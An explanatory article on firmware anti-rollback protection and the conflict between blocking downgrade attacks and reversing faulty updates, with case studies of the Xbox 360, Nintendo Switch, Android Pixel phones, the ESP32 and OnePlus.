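# Anti-rollback protection and the ability to reverse a faulty rule update on a chip

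## How devices refuse old software, and why this can block a repair

Anti-rollback protection stops a device from running older versions of its own software. Makers build it into phones, game consoles, server processors and many other devices because old versions often contain security holes that later versions have closed, and an attacker could reinstall an old version to exploit those holes. If a new version turns out to be faulty, the protection may also stop the owner or maker from returning to the last version that worked. This conflict between security and repair arises wherever software controls what an owner can do with the hardware, as in proposals for AI chips that would enforce rules on their users.

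Most of the software concerned is firmware, the low-level code that starts a device and runs its hardware.

### Signed updates and downgrade attacks

An update consists of a file, called the image, and a set of statements about it. According to *Terminology*, a firmware update glossary from the processor designer Arm, the statements cover the device and component the maker intends the image for, the image's digest (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), any other software it depends on, and information for anti-rollback protection. The maker signs the statements with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes one bit of the image, it no longer matches the digest, and changing the digest to fit makes the signature check fail.

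A valid signature shows who released the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software is still fit to run. A version the maker signed three years ago still has a valid signature, even if it has a security hole that is now widely known. Microsoft makes this distinction in describing a service that checks connected devices. Under that service, a device's software can be valid but still untrusted, and the device then gets a certificate that only lets it fetch an update.

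A downgrade attack installs an older, validly signed version of a device's software to regain its security holes or looser rules. Exploiting a well-known flaw in old firmware is much easier than finding a new flaw in current firmware, according to PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, a guide from a certification scheme for connected devices. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in the American research organisation's threat catalogue, reports that the hacking group BlackTech installed old firmware on Cisco network equipment, used the old weaknesses to insert its own code, and moved from small foreign subsidiaries to the headquarters of the companies it had entered. It also describes researchers who put outdated firmware on a cash machine and made it pay out money.

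### The check at start-up

The usual defence puts a number in every release and a minimum on every device. The number in the release is its security version number. It belongs in the signed part, so that nobody can change it without spoiling the signature. The minimum on the device is the floor, the lowest security version number that the device will still accept. When the device starts, the check runs like this:

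1. The boot loader, the first program to run after the power comes on, computes the digest of the image and checks the signature. If either is wrong, it stops there.
2. It reads the security version number in the image.
3. It reads the floor from protected storage.
4. It compares the two. If the image's number is below the floor, the boot loader refuses the image, and the device may enter a recovery mode. If the number is equal to the floor or above it, the image may run.
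5. If the number is above the floor, the device raises the floor to match, either at once or after some confirmation that the new version works.

Raising the minimum allowed version above the earlier one commits the device to the update, because the earlier version can no longer run. Until then, the update is provisional because the previous version would still pass the check, even though the new one is running.

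The security version number can differ from the version number that customers see. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design document for Arm's open-source firmware for small processors, recommends keeping them separate and raising the security number only when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose releases 4.1 and 4.2 both have security version number 2, and release 4.3 fixes a security flaw and has number 3. On a device whose floor is 2, the owner can switch freely between 4.1 and 4.2. After the device commits to 4.3, neither older release will run. A maker who follows Ban's advice therefore loses the ability to go back only when a release fixes a security flaw, rather than with every release, as happens when the ordinary version number serves both purposes.

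The floor must also be protected from tampering. Some designs keep no separate floor and compare a new image's number with that of the installed image. Ban accepts this only if the installed image sits in memory that an attacker cannot rewrite. If the image is stored outside the chip, someone with physical access could replace it, number included, with an older one, and the comparison would not detect the change. It is safer to use a separate counter that keeps its value without power, that only trusted code can raise, and that no code can lower. The counter must stay at its maximum once it gets there, because if it rolled over to zero, the device would again accept every release the maker had ever signed.

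PSA Certified lists several kinds of storage that can hold the version floor, including flash memory on the chip, a protected area of external flash, and a separate security chip. Flash memory is rewritable, so only the code guarding the floor keeps it from being lowered, and a maker could in principle design that code to allow authorised exceptions. A floor stored in fuses cannot be lowered, even with the maker's authorisation.

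### Counting with fuses

A fuse here is a one-time-programmable bit on a chip. It leaves the factory as 0, and the device can change it to 1 but never back. Fuses therefore suit a counter that must never decrease, but the counter can't use ordinary binary. The table shows a counter with four fuses.

| Floor | One fuse per step | Ordinary binary | What the binary version requires |
|---|---|---|---|
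| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | starting state |
| 1 | 0001 | 0001 | one fuse from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0010 | one fuse from 0 to 1, one from 1 back to 0 |
| 3 | 0111 | 0011 | one fuse from 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0100 | one fuse from 0 to 1, two from 1 back to 0 |

In binary, going from 1 to 2 requires a fuse to return to 0, which is impossible. A device that tried would set the second fuse while the first stayed at 1, giving 0011, which is 3. The floor would then be higher than the release just installed, which is number 2, so the boot loader would refuse the only software on the device at the next start.

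Counting one fuse per step avoids this, because each raise sets one more fuse and leaves the others unchanged. Engineers call this a thermometer code, since the row of ones grows like a column of mercury. It takes more space than ordinary binary. Microchip, an American chip maker, documents a counter of 255 fuses that the hardware decodes into an 8-bit number, the lowest firmware revision that the chip will accept. Binary would fit the same range of numbers into eight bits, but a more compact code would not help much here, because every raise must set at least one new fuse. A counter with *n* fuses therefore allows at most *n* raises, whatever the code.

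Four fuses let a device raise its floor four times in its life, while 255 would last a little over 21 years at one raise a month. PSA Certified advises chip makers to include enough bits for all the updates they expect during the supported lifetime, so they must guess at the start how many security holes will be found later. Faulty updates also use up raises. If release 3 is faulty and the device has already raised its floor to 3, the maker must issue release 4 and raise the floor again to block release 3. The bad update and its fix then use two of the four raises. After the fourth raise, the device still checks signatures and refuses any release numbered below 4, but it can no longer block a release numbered 4 or higher, even if that release turns out to have a security hole.

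Some devices do not raise their minimum accepted software version automatically. On one family of processors, according to Microchip's *Anti-Rollback*, the company that builds the product must put the new version number in the software image and separately write the new minimum into one-time-programmable memory. A person therefore decides when the new minimum becomes permanent.

### The same file for a repair and for an attack

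Suppose an owner installs release 4.3, the device commits to it, and a week later the owner finds that it corrupts data. The owner downloads 4.2 from the maker's website and tries to install it. An attacker who wanted to exploit the security hole in 4.2 would try to install the same file. The boot loader checks only the image, its signature, its version number and the floor, which are the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the owner's repair from an attack.

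MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry on defences against rollback, explains that a maker can repackage old firmware under a new version number. The re-release passes the check because it counts as new. This requires the maker's signing key, so the owner has to wait until the maker agrees that there is a fault and acts on it. If the maker has gone out of business, no re-release will come. A re-release also brings back the hole that 4.3 had closed, unless the maker fixes it separately.

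The chance to reverse a faulty update depends largely on when the device raises the minimum version it will accept. MITRE describes two arrangements, both taken from Arm. In the first, the device raises the minimum at a restart, as soon as the new image has loaded and passed its signature and integrity checks. This leaves no time for an attacker to bring back the old version or for the user to return to it. In the second, the device waits for a signed message from a management service, which sends it once the new version has shown no faults. The user can try the update and reject it, but during the trial an attacker can also bring back the old version and exploit its vulnerabilities. MITRE adds that an attacker could block the message, and that a device needing the message before it starts work would then never start.

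Another danger is that an attacker may falsely raise the floor, which MITRE warns can render the device inoperable. The attacker needs no signing key or malicious software, only a way to set the minimum above every existing release. The device then refuses all of them, including the one it was running. (A false version number can do similar harm in the repositories from which devices fetch updates.) If the floor is set with fuses, the increase is permanent, and the only remedy is a new release with a high enough number, provided the device can still receive one. Because of this risk, MITRE tells designers to consider carefully whether rollback protection suits their product at all. That is unusual advice in a catalogue of defences, and it seems sound for equipment whose failure would do more harm than a break-in.

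### Three kinds of fault

How long an update should stay provisional depends on what may go wrong with it.

The most obvious fault is that the device no longer starts. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update* reported that, according to users, an update from the manufacturer ASRock had disabled some Radeon RX 7900 XT and XTX graphics cards. Olšan explained in *ASRock „potvrdil“ problém s aktualizací BIOSu, která rozbila grafiky Radeon* that owners could still repair a card by starting the computer with other graphics hardware and loading a working image, old or new, or else turn to the warranty. Raising the floor too early would have ruled out the old image. A device can often detect this kind of fault on its own. Ban's design runs the new software once, performs a health check, and raises the floor only if the check succeeds,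 which may require one extra restart.

Other updates start normally and then misbehave. The device drains its battery, loses its connection to another system, or gives wrong results under a load that nobody tested. It passes a health check at start-up and commits to the new version, and the fault appears days or weeks later. To be able to restore the old version, the maker has to extend the trial to cover those weeks, which also lengthens the time in which a downgrade attack can succeed. PSA Certified rightly says that anti-rollback protection is no substitute for testing an update before release, but testing will not find every fault.

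The hardest case is a wrong rule. Some devices have a ruleset, which states what the user may do and is separate from the code that enforces it. An update to the ruleset may set a limit too low or forbid a use by mistake. The code then enforces the rule as written, so nothing crashes and no health check can find the error. People may even disagree about whether there is an error.

Attackers also gain something different from rolling back a ruleset than from rolling back a security patch. They want old software mainly for its bugs, so in principle the maker can restore a function the owner misses while keeping the bug fixed. Old rules may contain no bugs and still attract attackers because they allow more. If an update wrongly forbade some use, the owner who wants it back and the attacker who wants it for a bad purpose need the same permission. Rewriting the code can't solve this, so someone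 has to decide who gets the permission. There is a partial parallel in ordinary network equipment. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1601.002 Downgrade System Image Mappings* notes that attackers install older operating systems for their weaker encryption and fewer defensive features, as well as for particular bugs.

Security version numbers follow an order that the maker chose, usually the order of publication, so a higher number does not necessarily mean a stricter rule. If a faulty update accidentally loosens a rule, the stricter old ruleset is the safe one, but the device will refuse to reinstall it if the minimum accepted version number has already risen above that of the old ruleset.

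### What the standards ask for

The European standards body ETSI published *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), known as EN 303 645, as a baseline for connected consumer products. PSA Certified reports that the standard's measures for secure updates include an anti-rollback policy to prevent downgrade attacks. PSA Certified's own scheme strongly recommends anti-rollback protection at its lowest certification level and requires it at the two higher levels.

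The *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (IR 8259A), published by the American standards institute NIST (2020), includes the ability for authorised parties to return updated software to a previous version. It notes that some organisations want this ability in case an update disrupts critical applications, while others would rather remove the risk that someone returns a device to a vulnerable version, by accident or on purpose. The baseline does not make every capability mandatory, and it does not specify how a device should recognise an authorised party. A separate entry on settings, which is more relevant to a faulty ruleset, states that authorised parties should be able to restore a secure configuration when the current one contains errors.

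The documents are compatible in principle, because a device can refuse old versions in general and still accept one with proper authorisation. PSA Certified says that rollback should be possible for recovery, but only when authorised. The difficulty is building this exception so that an attacker cannot use it.

NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, aim for protection, detection and secure recovery from attacks. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, which refers readers to those guidelines, describes one recovery method, in which the device keeps a known image separate from the one it runs, and authorised staff can write the known image back after corruption or a failed update. If the floor applies to this spare image and rises above its number, the device will refuse it, so the maker has to renew the spare whenever the device commits.

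The standards are less settled for rules and settings than for software. A proposed amendment to ETSI's *EN 304 621*, a draft standard for network management systems, would extend rollback protection from software to security policies. Each policy would carry a version number that can only rise. Restoring a weaker policy would require an explicit override by an administrator, which the system would record in a log that shows any tampering. Under this proposal, a responsible person could still return to old rules when needed, but would have to do so openly.

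### Four questions for comparing designs

A reversion is a legitimate return to earlier behaviour after a faulty update. The person entitled to authorise one may be the owner, the maker or an administrator, but there may be nobody who can once the minimum software version the device accepts has risen.

A design that lets the device return only to the release before the current one exposes fewer old security holes than a design that allows any release the maker ever signed. But it can't reverse a fault that went unnoticed through two updates, because the previous release contains the fault too.

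A device may allow a return to the previous version until the new version first starts successfully, until a signed message arrives, until a set date, or indefinitely.

A customer or regulator may need to know which version a device is running. Some devices can supply an attestation, a signed statement about their software that outsiders can check. If the attestation gives the running version but not the floor, a device with a provisional update looks the same as one that has committed its update, although the first could be back on the old version after its next restart.

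## Game consoles: counting updates in fuses

A game console runs only software that its maker has approved. This keeps out copied games, but also other operating systems, such as Linux, and programs that owners write themselves. Anti-rollback protection on office network equipment helps the owner against intruders, but on a console the maker uses it against the owner, who can open the machine at home and may want an old version because it has a security hole. Microsoft's Xbox 360, launched in 2005, and Nintendo's Switch, launched in 2017, both count updates in fuses inside the main processor.

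### The Xbox 360's two counters

The Xbox 360's processor contains 768 fuses in twelve sets of 64. According to *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page from Free60, a project for running Linux and home-made programs on the console, one set counts updates to the second boot loader and five count updates to the system software. The rest hold factory settings and a key unique to the console. The page lists the fuse values of a console that has taken four system updates. Sixteen fuses in its system counter are blown, so each update uses four, and the 320 fuses in the five sets are enough for 80 updates. *Xbox 360*, an independent study of the console's architecture, also gives a limit of 80, but its figure of eight fuses per update would allow only 40.

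Every Xbox 360 keeps the original system software of 2005 and applies later updates to it as patches each time it starts. Without a further check, going back would only mean leaving out a patch. According to the architecture study, the console starts like this:

1. The first boot loader, which is built into the processor and which nobody can change, checks the second boot loader and starts it.
2. The second boot loader compares its own version with the boot loader counter in the fuses.
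3. A later boot loader unpacks the system software and compares the number of installed updates with the system counter.
4. If the numbers match, the console applies the patches and starts. If they differ, it stops and shows red lights.

The usual check accepts any number at or above the minimum, but the Xbox 360 requires an exact match. The updater blows the fuses as the last step of installation, which commits the console to the new version before the owner has used it.

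### Why Microsoft began to blow fuses

According to Free60, Microsoft originally planned to blow fuses only when an update closed a critical hole, much as Ban recommends for security version numbers. Such a hole appeared in the hypervisor, a small program that has full control of the processor and refuses to run code without Microsoft's signature. In system versions 4532 and 4548, the hypervisor did not properly check requests from other programs. NVD's *CVE-2007-1220 Detail*, an entry in the American national vulnerability database, records that this allowed someone with physical access to the console to run unapproved code.

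An update had introduced the hole. *Xbox 360 Security Hole Revealed, Already Patched* (Sasaki, 2007), on Gear Live, reproduces the discoverers' timeline, which lists version 4532 of 31 October 2006 as the first to contain it. The discoverers had their own code running on 16 November, and version 4548, released two weeks later, still had the hole. According to the same timeline, Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a patch on 9 January, seven weeks before the discoverers published their findings.

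The patch alone would not have stopped an attacker from downgrading a console to version 4532. Free60 reports that Microsoft started blowing fuses with the update that moved consoles from the two flawed versions to version 4598. The fuses set a minimum version by order of release, so they also blocked the versions before 4532, which never had the flaw.

Microsoft then dropped its original plan and blew fuses with every update. The 80 available steps were enough for this, but owners could no longer return to the previous version, even when an update had little to do with security. The November 2008 update, which redesigned the menus and added cartoon figures to represent players, was as irreversible as an urgent security patch.

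The boot loader counter increased less often. In August 2009 Microsoft replaced the second boot loader and raised its counter, because hackers had found a way to load the flawed hypervisor despite the fuses. The new boot loader contained a list of hypervisor versions to refuse. Such a list can block a bad version while allowing a harmless older one, which a minimum version number cannot do. But the previous boot loader had no such list, so Microsoft still needed the fuses to prevent a downgrade to it.

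### The Switch's expected number

Each version of the Switch's system software has an expected number of blown fuses. The following figures come from *FuseCheck*, a program that reads a console's fuses, and from the hobbyist documentation it draws on. They leave out some versions.

| System version | Blown fuses expected |
|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 2.0.0 to 2.3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0.0 | 3 |
| 3.0.1 to 3.0.2 | 4 |
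| 6.0.0 to 6.1.0 | 7 |
| 6.2.0 | 8 |
| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 |
| 19.0.0 | 20 |
| 20.0.0 to 20.5.0 | 21 |
| 21.0.0 to 21.0.1 | 22 |

According to Switchbrew's *Fuses*, the boot loader counts the blown fuses at each start and compares the total with the number the system version requires. Suppose a console has nine blown fuses. Version 8.0.1 requires nine, so it starts. Version 8.1.0 requires ten, so the boot loader blows one more fuse, resets the console and counts again, and then the version starts. Version 6.2.0 requires eight, so with nine blown the boot loader stops, and that version will never again start normally on the console.

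A low fuse count therefore does not stop the Switch from starting, because the boot loader corrects it. The correction also commits the console to the new version, and it happens the first time that version starts, before the owner can see whether games still run. A health check of the kind Ban proposes would have to come before the correction, but the sequence Switchbrew describes does not include one.

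Nintendo has raised the number less often than Microsoft did. The expected count is nine fuses for all versions from 7.0.0 to 8.0.1, so the fuses don't prevent a console from moving between them. Development units, the consoles on which studios write and test games, stay at one fuse whatever version they run. Nintendo can therefore exempt a group of users from the minimum version, and it has done so for its business partners but not for buyers. The blogger JonLuca called the scheme worrisome because each update permanently alters a device to stop its owner from changing it as they like.

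### When the maker's own update was faulty

Version 4532 of the Xbox 360's software came out on the same day as Microsoft's Fall Update, so the two were presumably the same release. If so, the update that opened the hole in the hypervisor also disabled consoles. Microsoft said the problem affected less than one percent of consoles, according to GameSpot's *Microsoft fixing fall 360 update*. BetaNews' *Microsoft's Xbox Hacking Fix Backfires* (2006) described an on-screen error code that prevented play. Other consoles still started but froze at random during games, as The Register's *Microsoft drops Xbox update clanger* (2006) reported.

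The cause may have been a badly written rule. BetaNews thought anti-hacking measures had caused the failures, and noted that they also seemed to affect people whose consoles had been repaired, including one owner who had only just got a console back. Gear Live's *Xbox 360 Fall Update Breaks Some Hacked Consoles* (2006) reported that machines with altered disc drives had failed, but that it was hard to tell whether Microsoft had targeted them. Microsoft confirmed only that new or refurbished consoles had failed. If BetaNews was right, a check meant for tampered consoles had caught legitimately repaired ones, and the software was enforcing the rule as Microsoft had written it.

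Microsoft soon published a corrected update, which protected owners who had not yet installed the first one. Owners of disabled consoles had to telephone the company, which offered to repair or replace them. The Register's headline put the price of a repair at $139. According to Free60, Microsoft had not yet begun to blow fuses with updates, so these owners depended on the company even without them. From 2007, fuses made that dependence permanent, because even a technician with full access to the console's memory could not simply write the previous version back.

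Later faults fell under the stricter regime:

- In February 2009, after an update meant to cure a sound problem, at least 30 people wrote on Microsoft's forum that their consoles had stopped working, according to Faylor, in *Xbox 360 Dashboard Update Killing Xbox 360s?*. Some of them no longer had a warranty and would have to pay for repairs. Nobody had established that the update was the cause.
- In 2011 an update left some consoles unable to read game discs. Microsoft acknowledged the fault and replaced the machines free of charge, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Xbox 360 broken after new update?*.
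- In December 2011 owners again reported that their consoles could not read discs after an update. This time Microsoft called it a coincidence and asked for about $100 per repair, as Consumerist's *Mandatory Xbox 360 Update Breaks Some Consoles, Microsoft Claims 'Coincidence'* (2011) related.

The two disc faults of 2011 looked much the same to affected owners, and what they paid depended on whether Microsoft accepted the blame. On a device that allows reversion, an owner can test the cause by restoring the old version. If the discs then play, the update was at fault, and if they don't, the drive has probably worn out. The blown fuses prevented this test, so owners had no good way to dispute Microsoft's answer. The irreversible floor has this drawback even when the update did not cause the fault.

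The August 2009 update carried a different risk because it replaced the boot loader, the program a console needs in order to start. If the power fails during the replacement, the console may never start again. Domke and Steil (2009), in *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew*, warned that about one in a thousand such updates had gone wrong on other systems. At that rate, tens of thousands of consoles would be at risk, and any that failed would be beyond repair. This was a forecast, not a count of broken consoles. Domke and Steil, who led the Free60 project, also had an interest of their own, because the update closed the security hole that their forthcoming software relied on. But the risk was real, and Microsoft exposed its customers' consoles to it mainly to defend its own rule.

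They advised owners not to install the update. On a console with fuses, an owner can choose the old version only before installing the new one. Xbox called the update mandatory in a notice, and only consoles with the latest software could connect to its online service, Xbox Live. An owner who kept the old version in case the new one was faulty could therefore no longer play online.

In June 2021, Nintendo withdrew version 12.0.3 of the Switch's software after twelve hours because of problems with network connections and memory cards. Withdrawing an update prevents further installations but does not fix the consoles that already run it.

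### Attacks on the fuse check

Hackers got around the fuses on some consoles. The architecture study describes several ways they returned updated Xbox 360s to vulnerable software or ran their own code on them. One, published in 2011, exploited the electrical behaviour of the processor and worked whichever update the owner had installed. Microsoft made it harder with a series of updates but blocked it only in a later hardware revision, about three years after its discovery. Early Switch consoles, like some phones, had a flaw in start-up code that could not be changed after manufacture, and Nintendo fixed it only in newly made chips. In all these cases, the attackers interfered with the program that reads the fuses, or took control before it could enforce the result, so they did not have to restore a blown fuse.

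The fuses still made attacks harder. Many of the Xbox 360 attacks required people to open the console and solder parts to its circuit board. According to the study, the fuses and the rules of Xbox Live together made vulnerable consoles scarce, even for researchers. This is a considerable gain for a company that wants to prevent mass copying of games.

But the attacks didn't help an owner who wanted to undo a faulty update without breaking any rules. Using the same techniques meant risking a ruined console and the permanent Xbox Live ban that Microsoft imposed on modified machines. The fuses still restricted anyone who used the console as Microsoft intended, even though the people they were meant to stop could often get round them with enough effort.

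### Who can undo an update

Only the maker can authorise reversing an update on these consoles, and only through a re-release, which on the Xbox 360 used up another of the 80 steps. A re-release can fix a console that malfunctions, but if the console can no longer start up far enough to install it, the owner has to send the console in.

An Xbox 360 cannot return to any earlier version once an update is complete. A Switch can in principle return to versions that require the same number of burnt fuses, but the table shows that few versions share some of these counts, and 6.2.0 shares its count with no other version. Neither console keeps an update provisional long enough for users to discover a fault in ordinary use.

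This strictness lets an outsider infer an unmodified console's floor from the version it is running, because the Xbox 360 requires an exact match and the Switch blows any missing fuses before it starts. When Xbox Live found the latest version on such a console, that also meant the owner could not switch back to an older one after signing in.

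## Android phones: raising the minimum version only after a successful start

Both consoles commit to an update before the owner has used it. Android waits to commit until the new version has started successfully. The rollback check is part of Verified Boot, which verifies Android's software at start-up. Google made the check compulsory for phones launching with Android Pie, released in 2018, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo's rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*.

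Anti-rollback protection guards against an attacker who has already broken into the phone but would lose control at the next restart. Google's *Use Verified Boot* explains how a downgrade attack could make that control permanent. The attacker installs an older version of Android, restarts the phone into it, and uses that version's security holes to plant code that survives later restarts. That code can also block further updates.

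### The rollback index

Google calls Android's security version number the rollback index and its floor the stored rollback index. Every release includes the index in a signed block of data. Different parts of the system can have their own index and floor, and the boot loader accepts a release only if every index is at or above its floor, according to *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, Google's documentation for the code that performs the check.

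Google requires phone makers to store the minimum version where the phone can detect if the operating system tampers with it, but doesn't require fuses. Google's 2017 Pixel 2 phone stores it in a protected part of its flash storage, according to Copperhead, which developed a security-focused version of Android.

Google advises makers to raise the index regularly. If a maker never sets it, every release has index 0, so the check never rejects any of them.

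### A good update and a failed one

Many Android phones have room for two copies of the system, in slots called A and B. The phone runs one copy while it writes the update to the other slot, so the old version stays intact. In Google's example, the release in slot A has the indexes 42 and 101, and the newer release in slot B has 43 and 103. Suppose the phone has been running from slot A, its floors are 42 and 101, and it has just written the update to slot B:

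1. The phone restarts. The boot loader checks the signature and the indexes in slot B, which are high enough, and starts the new version. It leaves the floors at 42 and 101.
2. Android starts properly, and the phone marks slot B as successful.
3. At the next restart, the boot loader finds this mark and raises the floors to 43 and 103. It will now refuse the old version in slot A.

The update is provisional until step 3. If the new version fails to start, the phone never marks slot B as successful, and the boot loader goes back to slot A. The old version still meets the floors, so the phone works again. If the phone had raised the floors in step 1, as the Switch does, it would refuse the old version and be unable to start the new one.

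The provisional period can last anywhere from a minute to a month, depending on when the owner next restarts the phone. The period is of little use to an owner who dislikes the new version, because Android normally returns to the old version only when the update has failed.

Google also describes an arrangement for systems that let people return to the previous version at any time. The boot loader sets each floor to the highest value at which both slots can still start. In the example, the floors would stay at 42 and 101 until the next update overwrote slot A. The previous version would then always be available to both the owner and an attacker. The boot loader would also have to verify both slots at every start, which may take longer. Google wrote experimental code for this but has since deprecated it.

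A phone can include a digest of the signed data in an attestation, so that outsiders can compare it with a list of approved releases. The digest does not cover the minimum version, so a phone between steps 2 and 3 gives the same digest as one that has committed.

### Unlocking the phone

On some phones the owner can also switch off the check by unlocking the boot loader. Google's rules require the phone to confirm that someone is physically present, usually by asking for a button press. The phone then erases all user data and resets the minimum versions to zero. While unlocked, the phone may run older releases, and it shows a warning for at least ten seconds at every start.

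This is a practical way to tell an owner's repair from an attack. Someone attacking over the internet can't press the buttons, and a thief who unlocks the phone erases its data. An owner who unlocks it also loses the data, unless there is a backup. This would not work on a console, because the maker wants to restrict the person holding the device.

### The same method on a small chip

The ESP32, a cheap processor with Wi-Fi from the Chinese company Espressif, uses the same method with fuses. A device built around it keeps two copies of its program. Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)* sets out the sequence:

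1. The device writes the new program to the unused slot, marks it as new and restarts.
2. The boot loader compares the program's security version number with the number in the fuses. If it is high enough, the boot loader changes the mark to "pending" and starts the program.
3. The program tests itself. The developer decides what the test covers.
4. If the test succeeds, the program marks itself valid, and the device sets the fuses to the new number. If the test fails, the program marks itself invalid and the device restarts into the old one.

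Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* confirms that the number in the fuses changes only after the program has become valid. Unlike an Android phone, the device doesn't wait for another restart to change it.

If the device crashes or loses power before the new program has marked itself valid, the boot loader finds the "pending" mark at the next start and returns to the old program. The boot loader therefore tries the new version only once, and a badly timed power cut can make it reject a sound update. Espressif advises developers to keep the self-test short for this reason, though a short test will find fewer faults.

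The ESP32 can raise its minimum version at most 32 times. Espressif suggests that developers first publish a security fix under the old security version number, and publish a release with a higher number only after confirming that the fix works. Until the second release arrives, the fix can still be reversed. AMD's server processors have a longer trial of this kind built in.

The boot loader raises the minimum version without waiting for a self-test in only one case, when someone loads the first program over a cable and its version number is higher than the one in the fuses. This does little harm, since there is no earlier program to return to.

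### Faults that a start-up test misses

In *OTA*, a thread on the ESP32 forum, a developer called jhinkle (2025) asked whether a program that has marked itself valid can later declare itself invalid and return to the old version. In jhinkle's example, the new program starts and passes its self-test, but the update has broken the code for the memory card. The device does not use the card on its first run, so the self-test could not have caught the fault, which appears several restarts later.

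Under Espressif's rules, whether a device can return to the old program depends on the security version number. If both programs have the same number, the boot loader can accept the old one, provided it is still in its slot. If the new program had a higher number, the device has already set the fuses and will refuse the old one, so the developer has to write a new release.

In *25.12.0 Incompatible With Latest Pixel 10 Android Update* (2026), a thread on a forum for router software, the owner of a Pixel 10 described losing all Wi-Fi connections after the March 2026 update. The phone started normally, so a test that checks only whether Android has started would have passed it. The owner believed that Android could not be downgraded and installed older software on a router instead. That belief may have been mistaken, since Google's warning about downgrades on the Pixel 10 concerns the May 2026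 update.

A January 2026 opinion piece in Android Authority listed other reasons to go back to an older version, including a bug that drains the battery, a graphics driver that works badly with some software, and the removal of a feature the owner liked. A better self-test might catch the first two problems, but it could not catch the removed feature, because the phone would be working as the maker intended.

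### Google's Pixel phones

Google's own phones have a separate minimum version for the boot loader, and unlocking the phone does not lower it. Google raised this minimum on the Pixel 6, Pixel 6 Pro and Pixel 6a with Android 13. On 15 August 2022, the day of release, Android Authority (2022) quoted Google's warning that owners who installed the update could not install older Android 12 releases afterwards. According to Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel*, the reason was that the update addressed possible security vulnerabilities in the boot loader.

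Developers needed Android 12 to test their apps on it. Two weeks later, on 29 August, Google published versions of Android 12 and its successor 12L for the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro that combined the old system with the repaired boot loader and the higher number. The phones accepted these versions, and the holes in the boot loader did not return. Some update standards describe this method, called re-release, in general terms.

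Other security holes did return, because the Android 12 version included fixes only up to February 2022 and the 12L version only up to July 2022. Phones running these versions received no automatic security updates. Google meant them only for developers, called them unsuitable for general use and warned that some apps might not work normally. It did not offer a version for the Pixel 6a.

Google has raised the boot loader's floor on more phones since:

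- In May 2025 it did so on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series, and Google warned that these phones would no longer run older Android 15 releases. The owner of a Pixel 6a, writing in the forum thread *Anti-Rollback after android may update (Pixel 6a)*, had installed the update without knowing this. The owner wanted to return to /e/, an Android version without Google's services, but its current release was based on Android 14, so the owner had to wait for the next one.
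- In May 2026 it did so on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold, which can no longer run older Android 16 releases, as 9to5Google's *Pixel 10's May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) reported.

These updates also created a risk for people who install software by hand. After a successful start, the second slot still contains the previous release with its old boot loader, which the phone now won't load. If the person then overwrites the working slot with something that fails to start, the phone falls back to the second slot and can't start from there either. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* recommends installing the full update a second time, so that both slots contain a version the phone can start. This protects against a later failed installation, but it doesn't help an owner who finds a fault in the May release itself,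 because both slots then contain that fault.

Owners who only take automatic updates face less risk, because the next update overwrites the slot that holds the old boot loader and leaves the working slot unchanged.

According to Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026), users complained that a Pixel could become unrecoverable if an installation was interrupted. Google's staff have access to signed recovery software that can repair such phones, but the company has chosen not to release it to the public. Users had raised the problem on Google's issue tracker for years without getting a solution.

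### OnePlus in January 2026

Unlike Google, which announced its changes in advance, the Chinese phone maker OnePlus gave no notice of its update, and most early public information about it came from users.

On 19 January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* named three builds of ColorOS 16, the system OnePlus uses on its phones in China: 16.0.3.501 for the OnePlus 13 and 13T, 16.0.3.503 for the OnePlus 15, and 16.0.3.500 for the Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro. Installing any of them reportedly blew a fuse. The warning came from a member of the developers' forum XDA, by way of the website DroidWin. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* later told owners of the OnePlus 12, some tablets and several phones from the related brand Oppo to avoid certain builds too.

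9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* quoted the forum post's warning that installing older software after the update made a phone stop working altogether. The warning covered OnePlus's own earlier releases and any independent Android version made before the update. Unofficial repair tools also failed, and DroidWin wrote that only a new motherboard could undo the change. None of these reports gave the number of ruined phones.

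Under Google's design, a phone that finds no acceptable system should enter a repair mode. These phones might not have got that far because the fuse, according to DroidWin, was linked to a boot loader that runs early in the start-up sequence. A phone that rejects this boot loader has no software left to run the repair mode.

OnePlus had offered packages for returning to older releases, but DroidWin reported that the company withdrew them for the OnePlus 12 and 13. An owner who had kept a copy and followed the company's earlier instructions could have destroyed the phone.

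OnePlus responded on 27 January in an email, which Android Authority published in *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). It confirmed that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades from certain builds to strengthen security. It promised to restore them in its next routine update and told customers who wanted to downgrade sooner to contact its after-sales service. It also confirmed that the statement applied to OxygenOS, its system for phones sold outside China. Earlier reports had suggested that OxygenOS was unaffected.

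OnePlus gave the builds as 16.0.2.50x, while users had reported 16.0.3.50x. Its statement did not mention a fuse, and it neither confirmed nor denied a claim that the update closed a hole that let thieves wipe stolen phones and sell them as working ones. Sattelberg, in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, guessed that owners would have to wait a month or two, noting that the company gave no further explanation.

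If the update blew a fuse, OnePlus would have to do what Google did for the Pixel 6 and publish older systems with a newer boot loader. If the block was only in software, an update could remove it. The statement fits either explanation. DroidWin asked why a measure needed for security should be temporary, and OnePlus has not publicly answered.

DroidWin also reported that OnePlus had begun gradually restoring packages for downgrading from OxygenOS 16. This is weak evidence that the company kept its promise, because DroidWin listed the return of the packages before the company's statement and did not say whether they worked on phones that had already installed the affected builds.

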